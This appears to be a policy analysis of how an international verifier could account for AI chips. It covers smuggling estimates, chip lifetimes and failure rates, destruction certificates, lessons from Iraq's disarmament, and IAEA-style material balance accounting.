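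The vendor count is also uncertain. A vendor that advertises chips may have none in stock, and a chip that passes from one broker to another could appear in both brokers' sales. Journalists wrote less about the number of vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range for that year to between 20 and 200.

The resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion-side estimate has an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging the two gives a narrower interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, because a high draw from one is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This assumes the estimates are independent, but both rely on many of the same journalists and five of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

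For the same reason, one of Epoch AI's conclusions is a little too strong. Epoch considers a total above 300,000 H100e "almost certain" because investigators miss so much. But some of the alleged chips may never have reached China, so its diversion-side interval extends down to 180,000 H100e, and its confidence in a total above 300,000 depends on the vendor counts.

### How far other estimates support it

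Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated chip smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria built on their figure to make an estimate that also covers 2025. Epoch AI compares both estimates with its own results. Because the CNAS figures cover only 2024, the cumulative chip count in the middle column is Epoch AI's attempt to add the two studies together.

| Period and unit | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
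|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 (combined) | 466,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's cumulative figure is about 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in H100e, because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent of the chips were of the H100's generation, while CNAS assumed 67 percent, with more of the slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk did. The headline figure of 660,000 is in H100e, so inspectors who read it as a count of chips would look for nearly 200,000 too many.

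The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates have overlapping intervals, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate. CNAS's interval is so wide, from about 17,000 to 772,000 chips for 2024 alone, that almost any plausible estimate would overlap with it. The three estimates are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and CNAS's model inspired the resale side of Epoch AI's, so a mistake in the original vendor counts would affect all three.

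### Comparing customs records

Customs statistics could provide a check that does not depend on vendors or indictments. For example, a verifier could compare China's recorded server imports from Malaysia with Malaysia's recorded server exports to China.

Smuggling would tend to make the Chinese figure larger, because an exporter evading US controls has reason to disguise the goods or their destination when they leave Malaysia. The Chinese importer has less to hide, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI. If the difference consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, each $1 billion of it would represent about 32,000 chips, or 56,000 H100e.

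But trade statistics often disagree for lawful reasons. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporting countries usually leave them out. Customs offices also generally record imports by country of origin, so China may count a server as Malaysian even if it arrived through Hong Kong, while Malaysia may have recorded an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers might also contain no restricted chips.

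A gap between the two figures would therefore be weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled. It would be more useful as a lead, because the totals come from individual customs entries, each of which should name an importer.

### Whether the two largest cases overlap

Epoch AI's table would count some chips twice if Megaspeed's missing hardware were part of Super Micro's $2.5 billion. In April, Epoch AI judged that Megaspeed and Company-1 were different companies, and noted reports that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres. Bloomberg later identified Company-1 as OBON, which supports Epoch AI's judgment.

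The December indictment weakens the rest of the argument. Prosecutors now allege that Super Micro servers also went to Megaspeed, and that Liaw was involved in both channels. The cases therefore share a supplier and at least one defendant, though the buyers differ.

A chip appears in both rows of the table only if it is part of the $2.5 billion, is among the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, and is absent from Nvidia's site count. Servers that went from Thailand to China would meet only the first condition. The servers that Liaw allegedly ordered through Japan are the obvious candidates for meeting all three. A thousand servers with eight chips each would contain 8,000 chips, or at most about 20,000 H100e if all were B200s.

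The effect on the 282,000 H100e depends on where those servers already appear:

- If they are in both rows, the total falls to about 262,000.
- If they are in one row, it stays the same.
- If they are in neither, perhaps because they went to China without passing through Megaspeed's recorded imports, it rises to about 302,000.

"More than 1,000" is a minimum, so a larger order would change the total more. It is unclear from the public allegations whether the $2.5 billion includes the Japanese order. Bloomberg describes the $2.5 billion as sales to OBON, which would exclude that order, but The Straits Times gives the same figure for the scheme in which Shao is now a defendant. In the most extreme case, all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips would be Super Micro's, and the total would fall to 171,000. Nothing in the indictment points to an overlap that large.

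The new charges could raise the final estimate, because the allegation that Megaspeed took part in diversion may matter more than the possibility that its servers were counted twice. Epoch AI's diversion model assumes an accuracy of 80 percent and a detection rate of 25 percent, so each 1,000 H100e believed to have reached China counts as 3,200. Removing 20,000 H100e of double counting would therefore lower that side of the estimate by up to 64,000. But the model also assumes that, on average, only half of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. If the indictment justified raising that share to three quarters, the same calculation would add about 89,000 H100e.

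### What a verifier could recover

In a known case, investigators can usually find the exit point, the last place where the records match the chip's real location. When a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*. The verifier could then ask to see a manufacturer's build records, which would show which other servers went to the same customer.

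Much of the undetected smuggling should have exit points too, because the chips were first sold new. A verifier can ask every first buyer to produce its chips or a record of their resale, and so identify the buyers that can do neither. This check is the most promising way to find where the chips in the gap between Epoch AI's central estimate and the alleged cases, almost 380,000 H100e, were diverted. It works less well for second-hand chips or when a buyer has since dissolved.

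After the exit point, diverted chips are usually split among many buyers, which makes them harder to trace. If brokers sold the 80,000 chips alleged in the Super Micro case in lots of 200 to 300, the chips would now belong to roughly 270 to 400 buyers, some of whom may have resold them. The American files might identify a few of the brokers, but those brokers would have to cooperate to identify the buyers. Some buyers would be especially unlikely to come forward, such as the Megaspeed customers that US prosecutors allege had ties to the Chinese military (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

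Until then, a verifier could record as smuggled the roughly 16,000 chips that prosecutors specifically place in China, if it accepts their evidence. The other 64,000 would count as diverted once evidence showed that they had left Company-1. Megaspeed's 50,000 would stay listed under Megaspeed while its census continues, and would become diverted if the company could not explain where they were. None of these entries would show who holds the chips now.

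Records in the country that received smuggled chips could help a verifier find them. The Star mentions a Chinese company, the parent of an official Nvidia partner, that disclosed to Beijing that it had bought Super Micro servers containing banned chips. The Chinese government therefore already has the buyer's name on file, while an American investigator might spend years looking for those servers. With China's customs entries and similar filings, perhaps backed by an amnesty, a verifier could find chips that never appear in an indictment.

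## Retired, recycled, destroyed and lost chips

When inspectors ask an owner to produce a chip that sales records show it bought, the owner may say the chip no longer exists. Many such claims will be true, since AI chips wear out and companies replace them with faster ones, but an owner with a hidden data center would say the same thing. To judge these claims, a verifier needs to know roughly how many chips should have left service by the cut-off date and what evidence those chips should have left behind.

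### Accounting lives and working lives

Large chip owners publish in their accounts how long they expect their servers to last. They use this estimate to spread the purchase price over several years of profits, so it doesn't show when chips are retired. A $30,000 chip reduces reported profit by $5,000 a year on a six-year schedule and by $10,000 a year on a three-year one, but the schedule doesn't change the work the chip does.

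By 2023, most of the largest cloud companies were depreciating their servers over about six years, according to theCUBE Research, which gives five years for Amazon. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) reports that Amazon shortened the accounting life of some servers to five years in February 2025 and took a $920 million charge. The charge affected Amazon's profits but did not cause any servers to stop working.

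The investor Michael Burry thinks even five years is too long, and puts the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. SpaceDaily quotes an analyst who expects chips to lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three or four years. Most of this dispute is about what old chips are worth, but a verifier wants to know whether they still run. A company can write off a chip that still runs, or keep one on its books after scrapping it.

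Evidence on working life suggests that chips stay in use much longer. According to a research note that Ma cites, Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server except for failures, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). He explained that some scientific customers need more precise arithmetic than the newest chips provide. Software updates also help keep older chips useful, and have made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to the note that Ma cites.

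CoreWeave has a signed contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the model came out. The contract is better evidence that old chips remain valuable than the statements of executives, who have an interest in saying so. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave also rented out a batch of H100s again at 95 percent of the original price when the first contract expired.

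The popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" is weakly sourced. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview.

### Interruptions and permanent failures

The most quoted failure rate for AI chips, 9 percent a year, comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. Meta used 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* attributes 148 of these to faults in the chips and 72 to faults in their memory. Those 220 faults are equivalent to 1.3 percent of the chips failing in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year.

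But a chip may survive a fault that interrupts a training run. When thousands of chips work on one job, a single fault can stop them all until technicians restart the machine or swap a part. Shilov's article extends the 9 percent to about 27 percent over three years, which would be the share of chips lost only if every fault had destroyed a chip.

Other failure figures would be even more misleading if a verifier counted each failure as a permanently lost chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models running through hardware faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2 to 5 percent a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. If every failure were a permanent loss, a fleet of 10 million chips would lose between 2.2 million and 4.6 million in a year.

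Delta, an American supercomputer, shows how much the two kinds of failure can differ. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta and projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to handle them. Delta also appears to be the center in the study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, where technicians replaced only 0.45 percent of the chips a year.

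Goedecke found longer records for Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 percent of the chips survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from above 90 percent in the coolest positions to just over 60 percent in the warmest. The table converts these and other figures to yearly rates.

| Evidence | What it counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
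| Meta's Llama 3 training, 54 days | Interruptions from chips and their memory | About 9 percent |
| IBM's clusters | Hardware failures, including repairable ones | 2 to 5 percent a month |
| Delta | Chips that technicians replaced | About 0.45 percent |
| Titan's best-cooled section, three years | Chips that did not survive | Under 1.7 percent |
| The same section, six years | Chips that did not survive | Under 1.7 to about 8 percent, depending on position |
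| A university cluster, six years (from an online comment) | Chips that failed | Under 3.7 percent |

This evidence is roughly consistent with 0.5 to 2 percent of well-cooled chips failing permanently each year. The range is uncertain because Titan's chips were much older designs that drew less power, and Delta is small. Poor cooling could make the failure rate several times higher.

New chips also fail more often in their first few months. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous research page, repeats a claim by the analyst Dylan Patel that 15 percent of deployed Blackwells have to be returned to the maker. This is weak evidence, and the page treats these failures as early faults that testing can screen out. But if the rate held for the 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, about 450,000 chips would have been returned. The buyer typically gets a replacement with a different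 serial number, and the maker may repair the returned chip and send it to another customer. A verifier without the maker's return records would then expect to find the original chip at the first buyer's site, but would find a replacement that isn't on any invoice.

### How many old chips have left service

Nobody publishes a count of retired A100s, but failure rates and market evidence allow a rough estimate. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so the average one is perhaps four and a half years old. If 0.5 to 2 percent fail permanently each year, between 2 and 9 percent would have failed by now.

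Owners will have withdrawn other chips that still worked. Amazon claims to have withdrawn none, while Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) describes large technology companies decommissioning clusters that are "barely two years old". Standard Mobile is in the resale business and gains from talk of a glut. CoreWeave's chief executive said in August that prices for older models were as high as they were years ago, or higher, which would be unlikely if the market were full of unwanted chips. Still, some owners sell whole clusters. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports that an equipment dealer offered 9,600 decommissioned A100s in 300 racks for $59.7 million in October.

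If another 3 to 15 percent of A100s are in warehouses, waiting for buyers or already scrapped, the total out of service is roughly 5 to 25 percent. The low end seems more likely, and 10 percent is a reasonable central guess. Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in the first quarter of 2022. At that pace it would have sold about 590,000 in a year, of which 30,000 to 148,000 would now be out of service.

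The share out of service must be far higher for the models before the A100. Microsoft's cloud stopped renting out machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips in 2023, seven to nine years after those chips were launched, and scheduled its V100 machines for retirement in September 2025, according to ornncompute's *On GPU Depreciation*. The supercomputer Summit ran more than 27,000 V100s until 2024. Perhaps 50 to 90 percent of V100s are out of service, and a larger share of the earlier models. These estimates are less certain than the one for the A100, because a cloud company can stop renting out a chip and keep using it internally.

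An error in the V100 figure would also matter less, because a V100 has about an eighth of an H100's peak 16-bit speed. All of Summit's chips together amount to some 3,400 H100e. That is still more than 200 times the draft agreement's threshold, so a verifier can't ignore a supercomputer just because it is old.

### From the rack to the shredder

A retired chip can take several routes, and its paperwork generally gets worse along the way. The entries below describe common commercial practice, which varies by company and country.

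| Step | Paper it normally leaves | Does the paper name serial numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Asset register, warehouse receipt | Usually the server's, and the chip's only if somebody recorded it earlier |
| Resale | Broker's invoice, shipping papers | Sometimes, on an attached list; often just model and quantity |
| Refurbishment | Test report, new warranty | Often the board's, because the warranty depends on it |
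| Parts recovery | Stock list, bill for parts | Rarely, since dealers sell most parts by type |
| Shredding | Recycler's certificate, weight ticket | Often for storage drives, less often for processors |

The last entry reflects why companies buy these certificates, which is mainly to have proof that nobody can recover the data on their drives. An AI chip's own memory goes blank when the power is off, so companies have little reason to pay for a list of processors.

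Retired chips can stay in storage for a long time. Vincent (2026), in *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, summarizes a warning from Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck that operators who don't plan a second use before installing hardware may end up with valuable equipment sitting idle. Chips idle in a warehouse are the easiest retired chips to account for, provided someone physically inspects them.

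Resale is harder to follow, but it is becoming more organized. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for AI computing, began matching buyers and sellers of used chips in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. A marketplace could make tracing easier if it kept the serial numbers from every sale, because a verifier could get the records from one company instead of many brokers.

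Unwatched chips are likely to go to China, where prices are higher. In April, the reseller Standard Mobile Company put used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 each. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers in China had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, that is about $10,000 per chip, or two to four times the reseller's price, though some of the money pays for the rest of the machine. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), citing Hong Kong press reports, says that by December Shenzhen dealers had run out of servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and buyers who wanted servers immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. An American company that sells its old servers to a broker may therefore unknowingly be supplying smugglers.

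The largest cloud companies say little about where their old AI chips end up. Microsoft reported that it reused or recycled just over 90 percent of its retired servers and components in 2024, but that figure combines processors that were reused with processors that were shredded. A verifier would need to know which chips were in each group, by serial number.

### The repair trade in China

Owners of smuggled chips can't send them back to Nvidia when they break. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* gives the lack of a warranty as a reason to repair chips that a lawful owner might exchange. Around a dozen small companies repaired such chips in July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. Two of them, both in Shenzhen, said they mostly fixed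 H100s.

At least a dozen firms in Shenzhen repair banned Nvidia H100s. One firm handles up to 500 Nvidia chips a month, or 6,000 a year, and tests them in a room with 256 servers (The Decoder, *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*). Twelve firms working at that pace would handle 72,000 chips a year, but this firm is probably one of the larger ones, and the true figure could easily be a quarter of that.

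Some repaired chips had not failed completely. PUKmedia's *China Sees Boom in Nvidia AI Chip Repair Business* lists software tests and fan replacements among the services, and one company's price of $1,400 to $2,800 suggests that many faults are minor. According to the article, Nvidia chips typically need repair after two to five years, depending on use. This is consistent with the evidence of long working lives, because a chip repaired in its fourth year may run for several more years.

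More serious repairs make a chip harder to identify. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent shops in China that take working silicon off dead boards. Suppose a shop has 600 units with good processors on bad boards, and 400 with dead processors on good boards. By moving good processors onto the good boards, it could build 400 working units from 1,000 that their owners had honestly reported as broken. Somebody could later present the leftover 600 empty boards and 400 dead processors as the remains of 1,000 destroyed chips.

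The repair shops could also help a verifier trace smuggled chips. Their customers hold the chips, and a shop that tests a unit before returning it will often have read its serial number. If China were willing to collect the shops' ledgers, a few dozen might identify more holders than years of American court cases.

### What the draft agreement requires

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Both this rule and the ban on salvaging parts apply to surplus as well as broken hardware. Parties may destroy chips only under oversight and by a method the technical body approves, and a certificate must record the destruction.

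Under the rule, any doubt about a chip counts against its owner. A company with 12 working H100s and five dead ones in the same room counts as having 17, which is over the threshold of 16, so it must declare the cluster. It can't get back under the threshold by throwing the dead chips away, because even sending them to be shredded is a transfer that needs advance notice and approval.

This seems harsh toward honest owners, but if a party could take a chip off the register by reporting it broken, a false report would be the easiest way to hide one. The ban on salvage is meant to stop owners from handing in bare boards and keeping the processors and memory.

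The ban on unsupervised destruction may be worded too broadly, because it covers "AI chips" with no exception for small holdings. Under a literal reading, a laboratory could lawfully run a single H100 unmonitored but would need oversight to throw it out. The technical body could set up collection points where owners hand in single chips and inspectors destroy them in batches.

Destroying failed chips looks manageable. If 0.5 to 2 percent of chips fail permanently each year, a country with 10 million chips would have 50,000 to 200,000 dead ones a year, or about 140 to 550 a day, which a few guarded facilities could shred. Surplus chips might be the larger burden if an agreement made many working chips redundant at once.

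Returning chips to the maker would need a special arrangement. When Nvidia replaces a faulty chip, it normally wants the old one back, and its technicians may reuse parts of it. The draft would let the technical body authorize such returns, which makes sense as long as the maker reports what happened to each returned processor.

### What a certificate should show

The draft leaves the details of the certificate to an annex that nobody has written. To let a verifier stop looking for a chip, the certificate would have to contain at least:

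- the processor's serial number, and the sales record or register entry it matches
- everyone who held the chip between the rack and the shredder, with the numbers of any seals on the crates
- the method of destruction and the size of the largest pieces left
- the place, the time and the names of the inspectors who watched

A shredder built for office computers may not cut AI chips finely enough to destroy them. An H100's main piece of silicon is roughly 3 centimeters across, and the memory stacks beside it are smaller, so a machine that cuts waste into 5-centimeter strips could leave some of them whole. Inspectors could require finer shredding or have operators crush the processor package separately first.

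Identifying the chip is the difficult part. Inspectors can read a working chip's serial number electronically, but they often have to identify a dead one by the markings on its package and the label on its board. Somebody could put the markings of a working H100 on a burned-out processor from a cheaper product and have inspectors destroy that in its place. One defense is to pick some units at random before shredding and X-ray them or take them apart to check that the silicon is the right size and design.

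An ordinary recycler's certificate from before the cut-off date will have few of these features. It may list only drives, or give only the weight of a mixed load. The owner chose the recycler and paid for the certificate, and no other government had an observer present. The recycler also had a reason to cheat the owner by selling the chips intact, because a dealer would have paid thousands of dollars for an A100, while its scrap metal is worth very little.

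Large companies have lost control of retired equipment even when the law required them to protect the data on it. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $35 million for failing to protect customer data. The firm had hired a moving company to retire old equipment, and the movers sold thousands of devices to a third party. Some ended up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them. In a separate replacement project, the firm found that 42 servers were missing. Companies have had no similar legal duty to protect worn-out AI processors.

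Most old certificates were written by people who had no arms-control reason to lie. A recycler who listed 500 processor serial numbers in 2024, for example, was probably not trying to deceive an inspector in 2028. The verifier can give such a list some weight, mark the chips as traced, and check the list against the recycler's invoices and the smelter's receipts. It should be more suspicious of certificates from the last few months before the cut-off date, when owners would know that the certificates would be used to account for their chips. If any serial number on an old list later turns up in a running server, the verifier should stop relying on every other certificate from that recycler.

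### Claimed failures, thefts and accidents

Failure is the easiest explanation to give for a missing chip, because some chips are certain to fail. Suppose a country with 10 million chips reports that 2 percent of them, or 200,000, failed permanently last year. That rate is only an illustration, but it is within the range consistent with Titan's records. If the true rate was Delta's 0.45 percent, only 45,000 chips failed, and the other 155,000 could be running somewhere else.

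Random variation would not explain a gap of that size. If failures are independent and the true yearly rate is 0.45 percent, the number of failures among 10 million chips should usually be within about 400 of 45,000. But nobody knows the true rate that precisely, because it depends on the model, the cooling and how hard the owner runs the chips. An uncertainty of half a percentage point amounts to 50,000 chips a year in a fleet of this size.

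The best test of a claim that chips have failed is to ask to see them. If they failed after the cut-off date, the draft's rule would oblige the party to keep all 200,000 dead chips until inspectors had seen them destroyed, so a false claim would require 200,000 convincing fakes. Owners had no such duty for chips that failed earlier, and most will have exchanged or discarded them.

Warranty files are probably the next best evidence for those chips. An owner whose expensive chip fails under warranty will normally ask for a new one, so the maker should have a matching claim. A company that reports 5,000 failed H100s but asked Nvidia to replace only 300 should have to explain the difference. This check doesn't work for smuggled chips or chips whose warranties had expired.

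Comparing similar sites would also help inspectors detect false failure claims. At a data center with 10,000 chips and a true failure rate of 0.45 percent, they should expect about 45 failures, and anything from 32 to 58 would be normal. A site that claimed 200 would stand out. A careful cheater could still add 12 false failures at each of 1,000 sites, hiding 12,000 chips in total. To notice that, inspectors would have to add up the failures across all the sites and know the normal rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

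Nobody seems to publish a theft rate for AI chips, so a verifier has to judge thefts one by one. Large thefts should leave records. At 2025 prices, an eight-chip H100 server cost around $250,000, and an owner who lost a truckload would normally call the police and the insurer. A false claim of theft is therefore hard to sustain for large numbers of chips. With 40 servers to a truck, an owner would need to report more than 300 stolen truckloads to explain 100,000 missing chips. A false claim is more believable for two servers, which are enough to reach 16 H100s. Even an honest police report shows only that the owner no longer has the chips.

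Accidents in transport are easier to document, because the carrier, the port and the insurer all keep separate records, often in different countries. A warehouse fire or a lost ship can destroy thousands of chips in a day and leave no serious doubt that they are gone. Partial damage needs more care, because an insurer that pays out on a damaged shipment often takes ownership of the goods and sells them to a salvage dealer, who may find that half the servers still work. The verifier should therefore trace a damaged shipment beyond the insurance payment to whoever bought the goods.

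Missing paperwork may be the most common kind of loss. Suppose a startup that bought 400 chips goes bankrupt, the liquidator sells the contents of its server room as one lot, and the buyer dissolves two years later. The chips remain in the account under the last documented holder, which no longer exists, and nobody is left to ask where they went. A verifier would be wrong to record these chips as "lost", because they were not stolen or broken and only their paperwork is missing.

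### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

A claim of destruction can remain in dispute for years when no inspector saw it happen, as Iraq's did. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up for destruction under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them, but that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest. It did not admit to destroying undeclared missiles and chemical weapons until March 1992, and it denied having had an offensive biological weapons program until 1995.

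UN inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied to Iraq, partly by examining the remains of those that Iraq had blown up. They had a reliable number from the supplier, and a destroyed missile leaves large pieces of metal that an expert can identify.

Iraq said it had made about 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed all of it in 1991. In January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that there was "no convincing evidence for its destruction". Iraq offered to measure what remained in the soil at the dump site. Blix replied in March that the results would be open to interpretation, and that inspectors would still have to establish how much Iraq had produced. The United States and its allies invaded that month.

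It took 13 years and an invasion to confirm Iraq's main claim, that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The American-led Iraq Survey Group reached that conclusion in 2004 after searching the country. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents too, but it could not document that all of them were gone, even with control of the country and its scientists. The destruction was also incomplete, as American troops later found thousands of old chemical munitions, mostly corroded leftovers from before 1991.

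Chips with makers' records and identifiable remains are most like Iraq's Scud missiles. Old servers shredded in 2023 are closer to its anthrax, since the recycler will have mixed the pieces with other scrap and sold them to a smelter, leaving no dump site to dig up. Inspectors in Iraq spent years accounting for a few hundred missiles, and chip inspectors would have to account for hundreds of thousands of chips.

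In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. Iraq deliberately evaded its duty to let inspectors watch, so its secrecy was itself a reason for suspicion. A company that scrapped its V100s in 2024 broke no agreement, and the lack of a witness is not evidence of dishonesty. Iraq's government also controlled nearly all the documents and witnesses. Retired chips usually pass through private brokers, insurers and recyclers that answer to different governments, and it would be difficult to falsify all their records consistently. This is less true of chips that Chinese companies bought, used and scrapped inside China.

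The closest parallel to Iraq would be owners rushing to shred chips in the last months before an agreement took effect. Some might do it to avoid inspections or the trouble of registration, and they could be telling the truth about what they destroyed. But their destruction certificates would look much like those of an owner who had shredded a few old boards and moved the working processors to another building.

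## Drawing up the balance

Separate estimates cover how many chips the makers sold, who owns them, how many were smuggled and how many have worn out. To learn how many chips are unaccounted for, the verifier has to combine these estimates and work out how wrong the result could be. Nuclear inspectors have done this with uranium and plutonium for decades, and their method works for chips with a few changes.

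### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The IAEA keeps a separate account for each "material balance area", such as a plant or part of one. The operator takes the stock from its last physical count, adds everything that has come in since and subtracts everything that has gone out. It then counts and measures what is actually there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

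PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300, ships 280 and throws away 5. The stock on its books is then 515 kilograms. If the operator finds only 512, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

Removals include recognized losses such as measured discards (material the operator has measured and disposed of), transfers to waste (material moved into waste storage) and nuclear loss (material a reactor has used up). Each entry lowers the book figure, so a dishonest operator could steal 3 kilograms, report 3 kilograms of extra discards and return the MUF to its previous value. The IAEA calls unverified entries of this kind "MUF tuners."

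Even when no material has been diverted, the MUF is rarely zero, because nobody can weigh powders and solutions perfectly. The IAEA combines the plant's measurement errors into a standard deviation for the MUF. It traditionally treats a MUF as significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, depending on how many false alarms it will accept. If the standard deviation in the example is 2 kilograms, the MUF of 3 kilograms is within the two-standard-deviation limit of 4. Inspectors would have no statistical reason to suspect a loss, but a thief could still have taken the 3 kilograms. Hiding a theft within measurement error is called "diversion into MUF", and it is easiest at plants with large stocks or poor measurements.

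Chips should be easier to account for than bulk materials such as powders, because an inspector can count them one by one. But until the makers share their lists of serial numbers, a verifier has to estimate production from revenue and prices, and that estimate has an error, just as the measured weight of a powder does.

### The same account for chips

For the world as a whole, the opening stock is zero, because the account begins with the first chip. Additions are the chips made, removals are the chips proved destroyed, and the closing stock is the chips that inspectors have identified:

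not verified = made − inspected − proved destroyed

Documents will link many of the unverified chips to a holder. The verifier subtracts these on a second line:

unaccounted remainder = not verified − reliably traced

With two lines, a government that distrusts the other side's paperwork can see how much of the account depends on it. At present, all of it does:

| Line | Million H100e, end of 2025 |
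|---|---|
| Made, estimated from sales | 20.2 |
| Inspected by an international verifier | 0 |
| Proved destroyed to an international verifier | 0 |
| Not verified | 20.2 |
| Attributed to seven named companies | 15.7 |
| Left over | 4.5 |

None of the 15.7 million counts as traced yet.

A working account would also need a separate balance for each chip model. In a single balance measured in H100 equivalents, counting one B200 twice would cancel out two and a half missing H100s. Nuclear operators avoid the same problem by accounting for uranium, thorium and plutonium separately.

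Both sides of the subtraction have to cover the same chips. If a verifier counted Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s among the chips made but forgot to list Nvidia as their holder, the error would create a remainder of 700,000 H100e even though no chips were missing.

National accounts work the same way, with imports as additions and exports as removals. When nuclear material moves, the IAEA compares the sender's figure with the receiver's and calls the gap a shipper/receiver difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar comparison from September 2026, which found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, or 170,000 H100e. Correcting for these chips would move them from Malaysia's account to China's without changing the world total. They overlap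 with the existing smuggling estimates, so the verifier should not add them to those estimates.

### From 4.5 million to about a million

To estimate how many chips are unaccounted for, Koopmanschap and Barten first subtract the chips with a named owner, which leaves 4.5 million H100e. They then write that much of this "can likely also be traced", which leaves "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for".

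The first step is arithmetic on Epoch AI's estimates. The second is a judgment, made without specifying which owners or records would settle it. Getting down to exactly 1 million would require tracing 3.5 million of the 4.5 million, or 78 percent. Tracing 60 percent would leave 1.8 million, and tracing 90 percent would leave 450,000.

The judgment is reasonable as an order of magnitude. Tesla and some of the larger neoclouds should be easy to find, but after them, each additional percentage point would involve smaller companies with worse records. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat the 15.7 million as settled and make no allowance for errors in the 20.2 million. They use the result as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and an error in the total could make that bound too low.

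### How an error in production affects the result

Five percent of 20.2 million H100e is about 1 million, which is more than Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 and about as much as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire remainder. By the end of 2026, when the stock may be around 45 million H100e, 5% would be more than 2 million.

Epoch AI made an error of this size when it counted Oracle's chips twice, which raised its world total by about 5 percent. According to its changelog, the correction brought the ownership total back in line with the sales total. A verifier should likewise keep two separate totals, because comparing them can expose a double count.

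Whether errors in production estimates shrink as the verifier adds up more data depends on their cause. Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's sales database run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. Suppose the total were the sum of 16 equal quarterly estimates, each off by 25 percent in a random direction. The sum would typically be off by about 6 percent, because the high and low estimates would partly cancel. But if every quarter relied on the same wrong price, the errors would all be in the same direction and the sum would still be off by 25 percent. The IAEA makes the same distinction between random errors, which repeated measurements reduce, and systematic errors, which they don't.

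If the errors in the four parts of the chip account are independent, the verifier can combine their standard deviations (σ) like this:

σ(remainder) = √[σ(made)² + σ(inspected)² + σ(destroyed)² + σ(traced)²]

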